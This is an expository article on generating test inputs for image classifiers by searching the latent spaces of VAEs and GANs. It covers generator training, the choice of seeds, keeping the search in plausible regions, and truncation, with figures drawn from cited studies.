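# Test generation in the latent space of generative models

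## Why testers search a generator instead of raw pixels

Latent-space test generation looks for mistakes made by a trained neural network, called the *system under test*. The tester takes a second network, the *generator*, which has learned to produce data resembling the system's training data, and searches its outputs for realistic inputs that the system gets wrong. Most published studies test image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list.

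A test consists of an input and the output that a correct system would give for it. *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2020) counts a test as revealing a fault when the input is of a kind the system ought to handle and the actual output differs from the expected one. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the input is a small greyscale image and the expected output is a digit from 0 to 9. People can collect new digits and label them by hand, but as the classifier improves, they have to label more digits to find each mistake. The paper's digit classifier was right on 99.15 per cent of its validation images, so someone would have to label about 118 new digits, on average, to find one mistake.

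A program that filled in pixels at random would in practice never draw a handwritten digit, because nearly all possible pictures look like static. A picture in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 pixels with 256 possible shades each. That allows 256^784 pictures, a number 1,889 digits long.

An image classifier will not reject random static. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, contrast classifiers with ordinary software. A square-root function can raise an error when it receives a negative number, whereas an animal classifier that receives a photograph of a car outputs the name of an animal. Pixel space is therefore full of inputs that produce meaningless outputs, which are useless to a tester who wants to know how the classifier will handle people's handwriting.

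### Small changes and hand-built models

One older remedy is to start from a real image with a known label and change it so little that the label surely still applies. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) changes the lighting of an image or covers part of it, and looks for changes that make several networks for the same task disagree. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left on a picture of a bend but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

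That is a real fault and easy to find, but the label can be trusted only if the change is small. Pei and colleagues point out that larger perturbations visibly alter the image, so a person has to check each one. The tests therefore stay close to images the tester already had. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, give the example of a newly made stop sign with a different font and a smaller size. Any driver would recognise it, but tiny pixel changes to a photograph of the old sign would not produce it.

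Testers can make larger changes to an input if they have a model of its structure. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, convert an MNIST digit into Bézier curves, which are smooth curves defined by a few control points. Their tool, DeepJanus, shifts these points and redraws the digit as a 28 by 28 image. The strokes stay smooth, so the digit still looks handwritten after modest shifts. DeepJanus changes roads in a driving simulator the same way, by moving points on the centre line.

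The drawback is that someone has to write the model. Digits can be described as strokes and roads as curves, but nobody has a comparable set of parameters for a photograph of a dog. Kang, Feldt and Yoo raise this objection in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* with reference to ImageNet, a collection of photographs of a thousand kinds of object. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) add that model-based tools work by modifying existing images, and so leave much of the input space untested.

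### The data manifold and the generator

A generator replaces the hand-written model and learns from data what can be varied. This is expected to work because real images are thought to occupy a tiny, fairly continuous part of pixel space, called the *data manifold*. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross et al., 2024) supports this with two observations. Random pixels practically never form a natural image, so real images are sparse. We can also imagine deforming a real image slightly so that it remains a real image, so real images are connected. For example, a handwritten 7 can lean a little more or have a slightly thicker stroke and still be a 7. Moving along the manifold means making changes like these, and there are far fewer kinds of such changes than there are pixels.

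The number of independent variables needed to describe a set of images is smaller than the number of pixel values, but it is hard to estimate. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated it from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. Their estimates were 7 to 13 for MNIST, depending on how many neighbours they used, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 pixel values. When they tested the method on artificial dog pictures with at most ten free variables, the estimates settled around ten. Estimates can also vary widely between methods. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) reports eight estimates for MNIST's images of the digit 1, of which seven fall between about 8 and 15 and the other is 85.

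A single manifold is probably too simple a description of image data. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) finds that the number of variables differs between classes in all but one of its datasets, which fits a collection of separate manifolds better than one continuous manifold. If so, a path from one class to another may pass through points that don't correspond to any real image. Testers only need dozens or hundreds of numbers to be enough to specify a realistic image, so they don't need an exact count.

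The generator takes a list of numbers, called a *latent vector*, and returns an image. The *latent space* is the space of all such vectors. For digits, Byun and colleagues used 32 numbers per image, and *SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) used 400. In a good generator, a small change to the numbers makes a small change to the image, usually one that a person can describe, such as a rounder loop or a shorter tail.

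Two kinds of generator dominate the early work. A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into a latent vector, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that vector. Training also pushes the latent vectors towards a simple bell-shaped distribution, so a tester knows where to draw new ones. The decoder then serves as the generator. A *generative adversarial network* (GAN), introduced in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), trains a generator to fool a second network, which learns to tell real images from generated ones. A plain GAN has no encoder, so a tester who wants to start from a particular real image needs another way to find its latent vector. Both kinds also come in conditional versions, which take a class label along with the latent vector, so a tester can request a particular digit, such as a 7, and usually get it.

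The generator's images may still lie off the true manifold, because it was trained on only a sample of real images. Kang and colleagues therefore treat how well they match the manifold as an empirical question.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose the tester picks a real 9 that the classifier labels correctly. The encoder turns it into a latent vector, the *seed*. The tester adds small random amounts to the seed's numbers, decodes the result into a new picture and runs the classifier on it. A *fitness function* scores the classifier's output. Maryam and colleagues subtract the classifier's highest confidence in any other class from its confidence in the expected class. If the classifier gives 0.98 to "9" and 0.01 to "4", the score is 0.97. If it gives 0.52 and 0.45, the score is 0.07. A negative score means the classifier's answer has changed. The tester keeps the latent vectors with the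 lowest scores, changes them slightly and repeats the process.

The loop needs only the classifier's output confidences. It can also run on raw pixels, so pixel search and latent search can be compared directly. Kang and colleagues ran one search over pixels and another over latent vectors. Both started from random points and aimed for the same level of "surprise", a measure of how unusual the activity inside the classifier is compared with what its training images cause. The two searches scored about equally well, but the pixel search ended in shapeless static and the latent search ended in something that looks like a digit. This is a judgement by eye on sample pictures, so it doesn't establish how often latent search succeeds. It does show that testers can't tell from a good score alone whether a picture makes sense.

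### When a wrong answer counts

A negative score is not yet a failure. Take the 9 again, and suppose the classifier now outputs "4".

- The new picture may still be a 9 to anyone who looks at it. Then the classifier is wrong, and the tester has what the search was for.
- The loop at the top may have come open, so that people read a 4 as well. The picture is a perfectly good digit, but the expected output is out of date and the classifier is right.
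- The strokes may have dissolved into a blob. No answer would be correct, and "4" is as good as any.

An input is *valid* if people recognise it as belonging to the task. Riccio and Tonella's criterion is that a human expert can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A valid input is *label-preserving* if its label is still the one the test expects. The blob is invalid, while the opened-up 9 is valid but no longer has the expected label. A *failure* is a wrong output on a valid input whose correct output is known. Validity is a weaker requirement than realism, since a crudely retouched photograph of a dog may look fake and still be recognisable as an animal.

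Byun and colleagues drew latent vectors at random until they had a thousand apparent failures on MNIST, then checked them by hand and kept 663. About a third were false alarms, even though MNIST is the easiest dataset in the field and the generator took the intended label as an input. The *test oracle*, which decides the correct output, was a person looking at each picture.

### Five datasets and a distance

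Many studies use the same few image collections. The last column of the table gives the estimated number of independent variables needed to describe the images.

| Dataset | What the pictures show | Usual format | Estimate by Pope and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 28 × 28, grey | 7–13 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ten kinds of clothing, shoes and bags; harder than MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | none |
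| SVHN | House-number digits from street photographs, often with neighbouring digits in view | 32 × 32, colour | 9–19 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ten kinds of animals and vehicles | 32 × 32, colour | 13–26 |
| ImageNet | Objects of 1,000 kinds | 224 × 224, colour | 26–43 |

Most authors measure a generator's quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced. FID runs real and generated images through Inception V3, an image-recognition network, and takes 2,048 feature values for each image. It then fits a multidimensional bell curve to each set and measures the distance between the curves, so a lower score means the generated set is closer to the real one. The VAE of Byun and colleagues scored 8.80 on MNIST and 91.49 on CIFAR-10, where its images were too blurred for testing. They warn against comparing scores across datasets, because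 the set with the worse score can look more real. FID also compares whole sets, so it can't show whether a single test image is valid.

### From attacks to tests

The idea of searching a generator came from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually imperceptibly, to make a network go wrong. In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) argued that the usual noise patterns would not occur in real use and explain little about a classifier's behaviour. They trained a GAN on MNIST, along with a network that maps images back to latent vectors. Starting from a real digit's vector, they sampled vectors from a widening neighbourhood until one produced an image that changed the classifier's answer. The resulting images differed from the originals in their strokes. Dimming the vertical stroke of a 5, for instance, made LeNet, an early image-recognition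 network, classify it as a 3. They also found that a classifier with 90 per cent accuracy often misclassified images after smaller changes than LeNet, which had 98.7 per cent accuracy, so the distance from the original vector served as a rough measure of robustness.

Song and colleagues searched without a starting image. They used a GAN that takes a class label, and looked for latent vectors that produce images of that class that the classifier mislabels. Five crowd workers voted on the true label of each image. One of the MNIST classifiers in the study had a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation below a fixed size could cause an error on 94.2 per cent of the test images. Of the generated images that this classifier got wrong, the workers assigned 88.8 per cent to the intended digit. The guarantee still holds, as Song and colleagues note, because it covers only small changes to existing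 images. This limit matters to testers because new handwriting differs from existing images by more than a small change.

Two groups brought the technique into software testing in 2020. Both wanted to test how a classifier behaves in ordinary use, without an attacker, and Byun and colleagues regard an unrealistic input in that setting as a false alarm. They used a conditional VAE, which saves labelling work because each image comes with an expected label. Kang and colleagues used an ordinary VAE in their tool SINVAD, which encodes a real image and searches from there. They argue that tying each image to one class makes it hard to produce one halfway between a 4 and a 9. Testers need such images to see where a classifier switches from one answer to the other.

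Recent studies use the same loop with different generators. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) uses style-based GANs, a newer design, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) uses a VAE that builds its latent codes from a fixed, learned vocabulary, and evaluates it on the five datasets in the table. Four of those five contain only images of 32 by 32 pixels or smaller, so most of these studies' results are for very small images.

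## Training the generator and choosing its latent space

A latent search can only find images that its generator can produce, so the tester first has to train or reuse a good generator. VAEs and GANs have different weaknesses because their training minimises different quantities.

### The VAE's loss

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the VAE. For each training image x, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every latent coordinate. These describe a small cloud of latent vectors, written q(z|x). Training draws a vector z from the cloud, and the decoder turns it back into an image. The loss for that image is

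$$L(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[-\log p(x|z)\right] + \mathrm{KL}\left[q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right]$$

The *prior* p(z) is the distribution from which a tester later draws new vectors. It is usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in each coordinate.

The expression before the plus sign is the reconstruction error. If the decoder outputs a picture x̂ and treats each of the d pixel values as uncertain, with variance γ, this error equals ‖x − x̂‖²/2γ + (d/2) log 2πγ, so γ determines the weight on the squared pixel difference. Many implementations fix γ at 1. Dai and Wipf (2019), in *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models*, partly blame this for the blur in VAE images. They learn γ during training instead, as do Byun and colleagues.

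The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far one distribution is from another. For a coordinate with mean μ and variance σ², it is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). A coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1 has no penalty, but its distribution is the same for every image, so it carries no information. A coordinate with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 is informative and has a penalty of about 3.8. Without this penalty, the encoder could place images far apart, and the points between them would not decode to sensible images. The penalty pulls the images' distributions towards zero until they overlap, so neighbouring vectors tend to decode to similar images.

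### Why draws from the prior can miss the data

The KL penalty compares the encoder's distribution for each image with the normal prior separately. A tester who samples from the prior needs these distributions to cover it together. Their average over the training data, called the *aggregated posterior* q(z), often has a different shape from the prior.

Dai and Wipf trace the mismatch to the loss. Close to the optimum, twice the loss behaves like (d − r) log γ, where r is the number of independent variables behind the images. This term falls without limit as γ approaches zero. For MNIST, d is 784 and ten is a fair guess for r. Each time training halves the squared reconstruction error, γ can halve too, and the loss drops by about 268. A better match between q(z) and the prior cannot lower the loss by as much. The VAE therefore finds the data manifold but may get the density of the data across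 it wrong.

*Matching aggregate posteriors in the variational autoencoder* (2023) describes the result as clusters and holes in the latent space. A vector from a hole may be likely under the prior even though almost no training images were encoded near it. *Characterizing and Avoiding Problematic Global Optima of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) points out that the decoder has rarely processed such vectors. The image it generates from one may therefore be poor, and if the classifier then gives a wrong answer, the tester has learned only about the decoder.

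### Two stages and a label

Dai and Wipf's remedy is a second, much smaller VAE that learns the shape of q(z).

1. Train an ordinary VAE on the images, then encode every training image to get a set of latent vectors z.
2. Train another VAE on those vectors, as if they were the data. It has its own latent vectors, u.
3. To make an image, draw u from the bell curve, decode it to z, and decode z to a picture.

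The second VAE should not have the same mismatch, because the vectors z fill their whole space. The first VAE's encoder fills any coordinates it doesn't need with random noise, which its decoder ignores. The second VAE therefore has as many input values as independent variables, so the factor d − r is zero and the incentive that caused the mismatch is gone. Dai and Wipf also tried training the two VAEs together, but the results were no better than with one VAE, because the extra parameters were also used to reduce the reconstruction error.

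Their measurements compare a single VAE that learns γ with the two-stage version. The mismatch is a statistical distance between the encoded data and the bell curve. Lower is better in all columns. CelebA is a collection of celebrity face photographs.

| Dataset | Mismatch, one stage | Mismatch, two stages | FID, one stage | FID, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.85 | 0.43 | 54.5 | 12.6 |
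| Fashion-MNIST | 1.37 | 0.40 | 60.0 | 29.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.08 | 0.00 | 76.7 | 72.9 |
| CelebA | 7.42 | 0.29 | 60.5 | 44.4 |

On MNIST, the repair brings the VAE's score into the range of the GANs in the same comparison, which scored between 6.7 and 20.3 after heavy tuning. On CIFAR-10, the mismatch disappears but the images hardly improve, so the image decoder must be limiting image quality there, which better sampling cannot fix.

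The two-stage VAE still produces images without labels. In a conditional VAE, both the encoder and the decoder receive the class label c. The loss has the same form, with p(x|z, c) for the decoder and a separate prior p(z|c) for each class. Since the label specifies the digit, the latent vector can describe other features, such as slant and stroke width.

Byun and colleagues combined the two ideas by nesting one conditional VAE inside another. After training, they discard both encoders. To make a test, they pick a label, say 7, and sample a vector u. The inner decoder turns u and the label into z, and the outer decoder turns z and the label into an image. The label is only what the tester requested, so the image may not match it.

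### GANs and style-based GANs

A GAN's second network, the *discriminator* D, outputs its estimate of the probability that an image is real. With G(z) for the image that the generator makes from a latent vector z, the original objective is

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

Training alternates between the two networks. Updates to D raise the value by moving D(x) towards 1 for real images and towards 0 for generated ones. Updates to G lower it by changing the generated images until D classifies them as real.

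A GAN avoids the VAE's sampling problem because G trains only on vectors drawn from the prior, the same distribution a tester will sample from. Training also uses no pixel-by-pixel error, which would favor blurry images that are roughly right everywhere. Maryam and colleagues note that GAN images are often more realistic than VAE images, but that GANs are harder to train. The objective doesn't require every real image to have a latent vector, and G may learn only part of the variety in the data, a failure called mode collapse.

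In a plain GAN, the latent vector z enters at the first layer, and changing one of its numbers can alter many things in the picture. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) introduced StyleGAN, which divides the generator into two networks. A *mapping network* of eight layers turns z into an intermediate code, w. A *synthesis network* of 18 layers then builds the image, with two layers for each resolution from 4 × 4 to 1024 × 1024. At each of these layers, w adjusts the strength of the features. Separate noise inputs supply random fine detail.

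The vectors z have to follow a bell curve, but the codes w can follow whatever distribution suits the images, so separate directions in the space of codes can more easily control separate features. *StyleGAN2 Distillation for Feed-forward Image Manipulation* (2020) therefore describes this space as less entangled than the space of z. In *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024), Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues use w in their test generator, Mimicry, for this reason. They cite earlier studies in which changes to z produced erratic changes in the image.

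Since every layer receives the code separately, a user can also give different layers different codes. Early layers work on a coarse grid and late layers on a fine one, so the choice of layer determines the scale of the change in the image. In StyleGAN2, the version that Weißl and colleagues trained for their smaller datasets, the first three layers mostly control overall shape and perspective. The next four control textures and finer structure, and the remaining layers control little besides colour. Mimicry uses this separate control to blend two images layer by layer.

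The same division can help to preserve labels. In *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019) changed only the fine layers and assumed that the label would stay the same. This assumption is reasonable for classifying handwritten digits or detecting smiles, but it would fail for a classifier that sorts ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

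In a class-conditional StyleGAN, the mapping network receives the label together with z. The synthesis network receives only w, so w has to encode the class along with everything else, and a tester who changes w may change the class too. This is useful for moving between classes, but it makes the expected label less certain. In a conditional VAE, by contrast, the decoder still receives the original label after the tester changes the latent vector.

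### Encoding a seed or sampling one

Kang and colleagues encode test images that neither the VAE nor the classifier saw in training. These images are already labelled, so the expected output is known. However, the search starts from the decoder's reconstruction, and the original label applies to that only if the reconstruction is faithful. In their study, VAEs with very small latent spaces reconstructed one unusual 7 as a 3, a 4 or a 9.

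With a GAN, the tester has to find a code whose output matches the real image, and *GAN Inversion* (2021) surveys ways of doing this. Gowal and colleagues use optimisation, starting from the average of many codes. They decode the code, compare the result with the target, adjust the code to reduce the difference, and repeat. They compare both the pixels and the activations inside VGG, an image-recognition network. They found that several codes can produce the same image and that some of these are unsuitable for mixing with other images, so they added a loss term that favours codes that can be mixed.

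Another option is to train a separate encoder for the finished GAN. *Comparing the latent space of generative models* (2022) trains its encoder on generated images, whose codes are known. The generator can produce unlimited training images, so overfitting is not a concern. Reconstructions of generated images were almost indistinguishable from the originals, but images outside the generator's range were harder to recover. This is a problem for testers, who would like to start from unusual real images. Allowing a different code at each layer makes it easier to match a real image, according to *Prior Image-Constrained Reconstruction using Style-Based Generative Models* (2021).

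A generator's range can extend somewhat beyond its training data. In *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network* (2016), inversion preserved the identity and style of MNIST digits. It also reconstructed handwritten characters well when they came from alphabets that were not in the GAN's training data.

Sampling a seed needs no real image. Weißl and colleagues pick a class, draw a random vector, generate an image and run the classifier on it. If the predicted class differs from the requested one, they draw again. This gives an unlimited supply of seeds that are not tied to the existing test set. The weakness is that the requested class becomes the expected label without a person looking at the image, and the only check is the prediction of the system under test. If the generator is given the class 4 but produces an image that people would read as a 9, and the classifier predicts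 4, the seed is accepted and the whole search runs with the wrong expected label.

Maryam and colleagues seeded their VAEs with encoded test images and their conditional GANs with sampled vectors. They prefer encoding for a VAE because it keeps the tests closer to the original image and helps preserve the label. They made 100 seeds for each generator and kept those that the classifier labelled correctly.

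| Task | Encoded VAE seeds kept | Sampled GAN seeds kept |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 | 99 |
| SVHN | 66 | 84 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 | 69 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 | 85 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25 | 99 |

The VAE seeds began as real photographs with reliable labels, so the low counts come mostly from damage during reconstruction. The CIFAR-10 classifier was 86.38 per cent accurate but recognised only 39 of the 100 reconstructions. An encoded seed is close to real data only if the VAE is good enough for the dataset. The remaining seeds are probably not representative either, because images that stay recognisable after blurring are likely to be the easy ones.

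### How generator quality limits testing

Byun and colleagues evaluated their two-stage conditional VAE with a reconstruction score, computed on validation images passed through the encoder and decoder, and a sampling score, computed on new images generated from random vectors. TaxiNet is a set of runway images for an aircraft that taxis by itself, and the classifier has to predict how far the aircraft is from the centre line.

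| Dataset | Latent coordinates | Reconstruction FID | Sampling FID | Used for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 32 | 6.64 | 8.80 | yes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 32 | 17.97 | 23.86 | yes |
| CIFAR-10 | 64 | 78.06 | 91.49 | no |
| TaxiNet | 32 | 161.32 | 157.65 | no |

They dropped TaxiNet along with CIFAR-10, because its generated images were not reliably realistic either. Both datasets already have bad reconstruction scores, so the problem starts in the decoder, before any sampling. TaxiNet's reconstructed runway images lost their fine texture. Of the four datasets, only TaxiNet comes from a safety-critical task.

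Style-based GANs do much better on small images. Weißl and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 networks that reached an FID of 0.91 on MNIST, 2.34 on Fashion-MNIST and 4.20 on SVHN. Dai and Wipf warn that two common programs for computing FID can give different results, so scores from different studies are only roughly comparable. Even so, a difference in software is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

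The tester also has to choose the number of latent coordinates. Kang and colleagues trained VAEs with between 1 and 2,000 coordinates on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, reconstructed the test images and counted how many the classifier still labelled correctly. Accuracy was poor with very few coordinates, then rose and levelled off. It began to fall once there were more coordinates than pixels in the image. From ten coordinates upwards, accuracy varied by no more than ten per cent, which fits the estimate of 7 to 13 independent variables for MNIST. Simple fully connected networks did slightly better than convolutional ones, which process an image patch by patch.

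A wide range of sizes therefore works for reconstruction, but a search also visits vectors that no real image produces. Kang and colleagues suggest a small latent space once accuracy has levelled off, because it is quicker to search. Byun and colleagues started from 64 coordinates, the number in Dai and Wipf's experiments, and kept halving it as long as the sampling FID stayed about the same. In their experience, finding the smallest size that kept the quality was key to getting realistic tests. Dai and Wipf had argued that a VAE ignores its spare coordinates, and in their experiments the quality of random samples held steady over a wide range of sizes. The two findings can both be right, because a search for errors explores the latent space much more aggressively than random sampling does and may exploit coordinates that the decoder only mostly ignores. Searching over a coordinate that the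 decoder ignores completely still wastes effort, since changing it gives the classifier the same picture.

For photographs, the design of the network matters more than the number of coordinates. Kang and colleagues used a classifier for ten ImageNet classes, with the photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. It classified 67.4 per cent of the original test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 59.5 per cent on images reconstructed by a very deep VAE, a network with many layers of latent variables, and to 32.6 per cent on those reconstructed by a simple VAE. Random guessing would give 10 per cent. The simple VAE therefore removes more than half of the classifier's accuracy before any search begins. Even the very deep VAE lowers accuracy by nearly eight percentage points, and a tester who didn't measure this loss first could mistake the resulting errors for faults found by the search.

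A better generator takes more computing resources to train. Kang and colleagues could not retrain the very deep VAE, which needs up to 99 gigabytes of graphics memory, so they used a pretrained one. On a single graphics card, Maryam and colleagues needed 6 minutes to train a VAE for MNIST and 15 days to train a GAN for ImageNet. The generator can also be far larger than the network being tested. In Byun and Rayadurgam's *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020), the MNIST classifier has 594,922 trainable parameters and the generator has 21,860,515, about 37 times as many.

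## Keeping the search where the generator is reliable

A generator turns any vector of the right length into an image, even a vector unlike those it processed in training. A search that rewards misclassification can easily drift towards such vectors, because the classifier often mislabels meaningless images too. The tester therefore has to keep the search among vectors the generator handles well.

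Byun and colleagues illustrate the risk with a latent space of two coordinates. The bell curve's density is 0.0585 at the point (1, 1) and 0.0000196 at (3, 3), about 3,000 times lower. Few training images have encodings near (3, 3), so the decoder is less likely to produce a realistic image there. In two dimensions, a search should therefore stay near the centre. Their digit generator has 32 coordinates, though, and in 32 dimensions very few points drawn from the bell curve lie near the centre.

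### Where the typical vectors lie

For k coordinates, the density of the standard bell curve is

$$p(u) = (2\pi)^{-k/2}\, e^{-\|u\|^2/2}$$

where ‖u‖, the *norm*, is the vector's distance from the origin. The density is highest at the origin, but a random draw practically never lands near it, because there is so little room there. In 32 dimensions, the room at distance r grows as r³¹. Between r = 1 and r = 5.6, the density falls by a factor of about four million, while the room grows by a factor of about 10²³. Draws therefore concentrate in a shell of radius √32, or about 5.7. *Diamond in the rough* (2021) works out how thin the shell is: the norm's standard deviation tends towards 0.7, however many coordinates there are. With 32 coordinates, nearly all draws have norms between 4 and 7.5. With 400, they lie between about 18 and 22.

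A search can leave the shell by moving inward or outward. Blending two vectors moves it inward. The average of two independent draws has half the variance of a single draw in each coordinate, so its norm is smaller by a factor of about √2, as *Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models* (2017) derives. With 32 coordinates, the midpoint has a norm near 4, and fewer than one random draw in a hundred is that close to the origin. With 100 coordinates, only about one draw in 100,000 is as close as the midpoint. *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016) shows that a GAN's pictures get visibly worse in the middle of a straight path between two vectors. It proposes following an arc around the sphere instead, which keeps the norm about the same.

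Random mutation tends to move latent vectors away from the origin. Adding independent, zero-mean noise with standard deviation δ to each of a vector's k coordinates raises its squared norm by kδ² on average. With 32 coordinates and δ = 0.5, four successive mutations double a typical vector's squared norm, increasing its norm from about 5.7 to 8.

A correct norm is necessary but not sufficient. In *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024) tested a vector whose numbers were all equal, scaled to the most likely norm. Two large image generators, which turn random noise into a picture over many steps, failed to produce a sensible image from it. Ordinary random draws rescaled to the same norm worked well. The origin also failed, although it has a far higher density than any realistic draw. The researchers attribute these failures to the network relying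 on many statistical features of its training vectors, of which the norm is only one.

Finding a latent vector that reproduces a seed image well doesn't guarantee that the surrounding region is safe to search. Bodin and colleagues found latent vectors for 200 ImageNet photographs and tested whether the numbers in each vector looked like draws from a normal distribution. Many vectors reproduced their photograph well but failed the test, and blending such vectors often produced poor images. Even a vector that passes every such test may fall in a gap between classes.

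*Defining latent spaces by example* (2025) builds a small search space from example images for generators of this kind. The space is designed so that every point in it corresponds to a valid output of the model. Most test generation methods instead search the original latent space and restrict where the search can go.

### Rewarding plausible vectors

Byun and colleagues add a *plausibility* term to the quantity that their particle-swarm search maximises:

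$$o_2(u) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-u_i^2}$$

The other term measures the classifier's uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1. The plausibility term is highest at the origin, where each coordinate contributes 1, so with 32 coordinates its maximum is 32, not 1 as the paper states. This error did not necessarily affect the experiments, because Byun and colleagues set the weights of the two terms by trial.

The shape of the term is a bigger problem. It favours the origin, which scores 32, over a random draw, which scores about 18.5 on average. It also barely penalises a few extreme coordinates, because each can lower the score by at most 1. A vector with five coordinates at 10 and the rest at 0 still scores 27, although its norm is 22. The true log-density subtracts half the squared norm, so it would penalise that vector heavily, but it is also highest at the origin. A penalty on the distance from the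 shell, (‖u‖ − √k)², would discourage both the origin and vectors with such large norms, though it would still accept the equal-valued vector that Bodin and colleagues tried.

The search produced fewer valid tests than random sampling. On MNIST, only 310 of its thousand apparent failures were valid, compared with 663 from random sampling. On Fashion-MNIST, the counts were 542 and 687. A search for images that confuse the classifier will also tend to find images that confuse people. Byun and colleagues acknowledge the tension between the two terms. They report no search without the plausibility term, so that term may have helped somewhat.

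### Clamping to the training range

Maryam and colleagues record the minimum and maximum latent values observed while training the generator, and reset any value that mutation pushes outside this range. This hard limit is useful because their search doubles its mutation step whenever progress stalls.

Clamping keeps each coordinate within its recorded range, but it still allows unlikely combinations. With 32 coordinates, each limited to between −4 and 4, the corners of the permitted box have a norm of 22.6, four times that of a typical draw. Even a point picked uniformly at random from the box has a norm of about 13. The box also includes the region around the origin, where draws rarely fall.

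Maryam and colleagues did not run their search without clamping, so the benefit of clamping is unknown. It does not guarantee valid images. With a VAE and their larger mutation step, both human assessors accepted 73 of 99 misclassified MNIST images as digits, but only 26 of 66 SVHN images.

In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) limit the total size of the changes that a search makes to a seed, counting changes both to the latent vector and inside the generator's layers. This keeps the search close to a seed that already decodes well. In their earlier experiments, people judged that about 80 per cent of the resulting tests still had the seed's label. A tighter limit raises that share, but each test then takes more computation to find.

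*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) compares several limits on a StyleGAN trained on faces. *Precision* is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and *recall* is the share of real images that the generator's output covers. Limits on the input vectors z, including clamping each coordinate to a range, gave a clearly worse trade-off between the two than limits on the intermediate codes w. Density in z was also a poor guide to image quality, which counts against clamping coordinates there. The best method fitted a normal distribution to the codes w and moved each outlying code to the nearest point on an ellipsoid of higher density. An ellipsoid accounts for how the coordinates vary together, which separate limits on each coordinate do not. These results are for random samples, and a search may test the limits harder.

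The same paper gives a reason to search among the codes w. Of half a million straight lines drawn between codes that produced realistic faces, only 2.4 per cent passed through a substantial stretch of unrealistic images. By that measure, blending codes w is much safer than blending vectors z.

### Truncation

*Truncation* moves every code towards the average code w̄:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

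At ψ = 1 nothing changes, and at ψ = 0 every image is the same. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* justifies moving towards the centre, w̄, on the grounds that low-density regions have little training data and are therefore hard for a generator to learn. For its face generator, w̄ decodes to a sort of average face, so moving towards it is safe even though the centre is untypical.

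*Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space* (2020) finds that truncation removes nearly all visible artefacts from faces but makes the faces more alike. FID can therefore get worse even as individual pictures get better. In *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers* (2023), FID rose from about 37 without truncation to about 81 at ψ = 0.5. The lost variety may include inputs a tester wants. In the 2019 comparison, the least realistic faces often had hats, microphones or something covering part of the face, and the most realistic ones had fewer such features. A face recogniser could well have faults with hats, and heavy truncation would make those faults harder to find.

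Truncation causes a further problem in generators that take a class label, because the average code over all classes doesn't represent any one class. In *Art Creation with Multi-Conditional StyleGANs*, Dobler, Hübscher and colleagues (2022) used a generator to produce flower paintings and lowered ψ. The flowers gradually disappeared, and the average code produced a poor painting. When they truncated towards the average code of flower paintings instead, the flowers remained and became more distinct. Truncation towards the overall average can therefore change the correct label of a test.

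### The 2026 truncation study

Merabishvili and colleagues measured how truncation affects testing with Mimicry, which blends images layer by layer. They used existing class-conditional StyleGAN2 generators. For each seed, they generated an image at a chosen ψ, then mixed in the code of a rival class and searched for the smallest amount of mixing that changed the classifier's prediction. The mixed image had to stay similar to the unmixed one. They tried six fixed values of ψ from 1.0 to 0.5, and an *adaptive* schedule that lowers ψ for each seed only until the seed passes the automatic checks. Some seeds that fail the checks at ψ = 1 pass at a lower value.

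They also tested a simpler method, *first-flip search*, which needs no rival class. It keeps the latent vector and the class label fixed, lowers ψ in steps, and stops as soon as the classifier's prediction changes.

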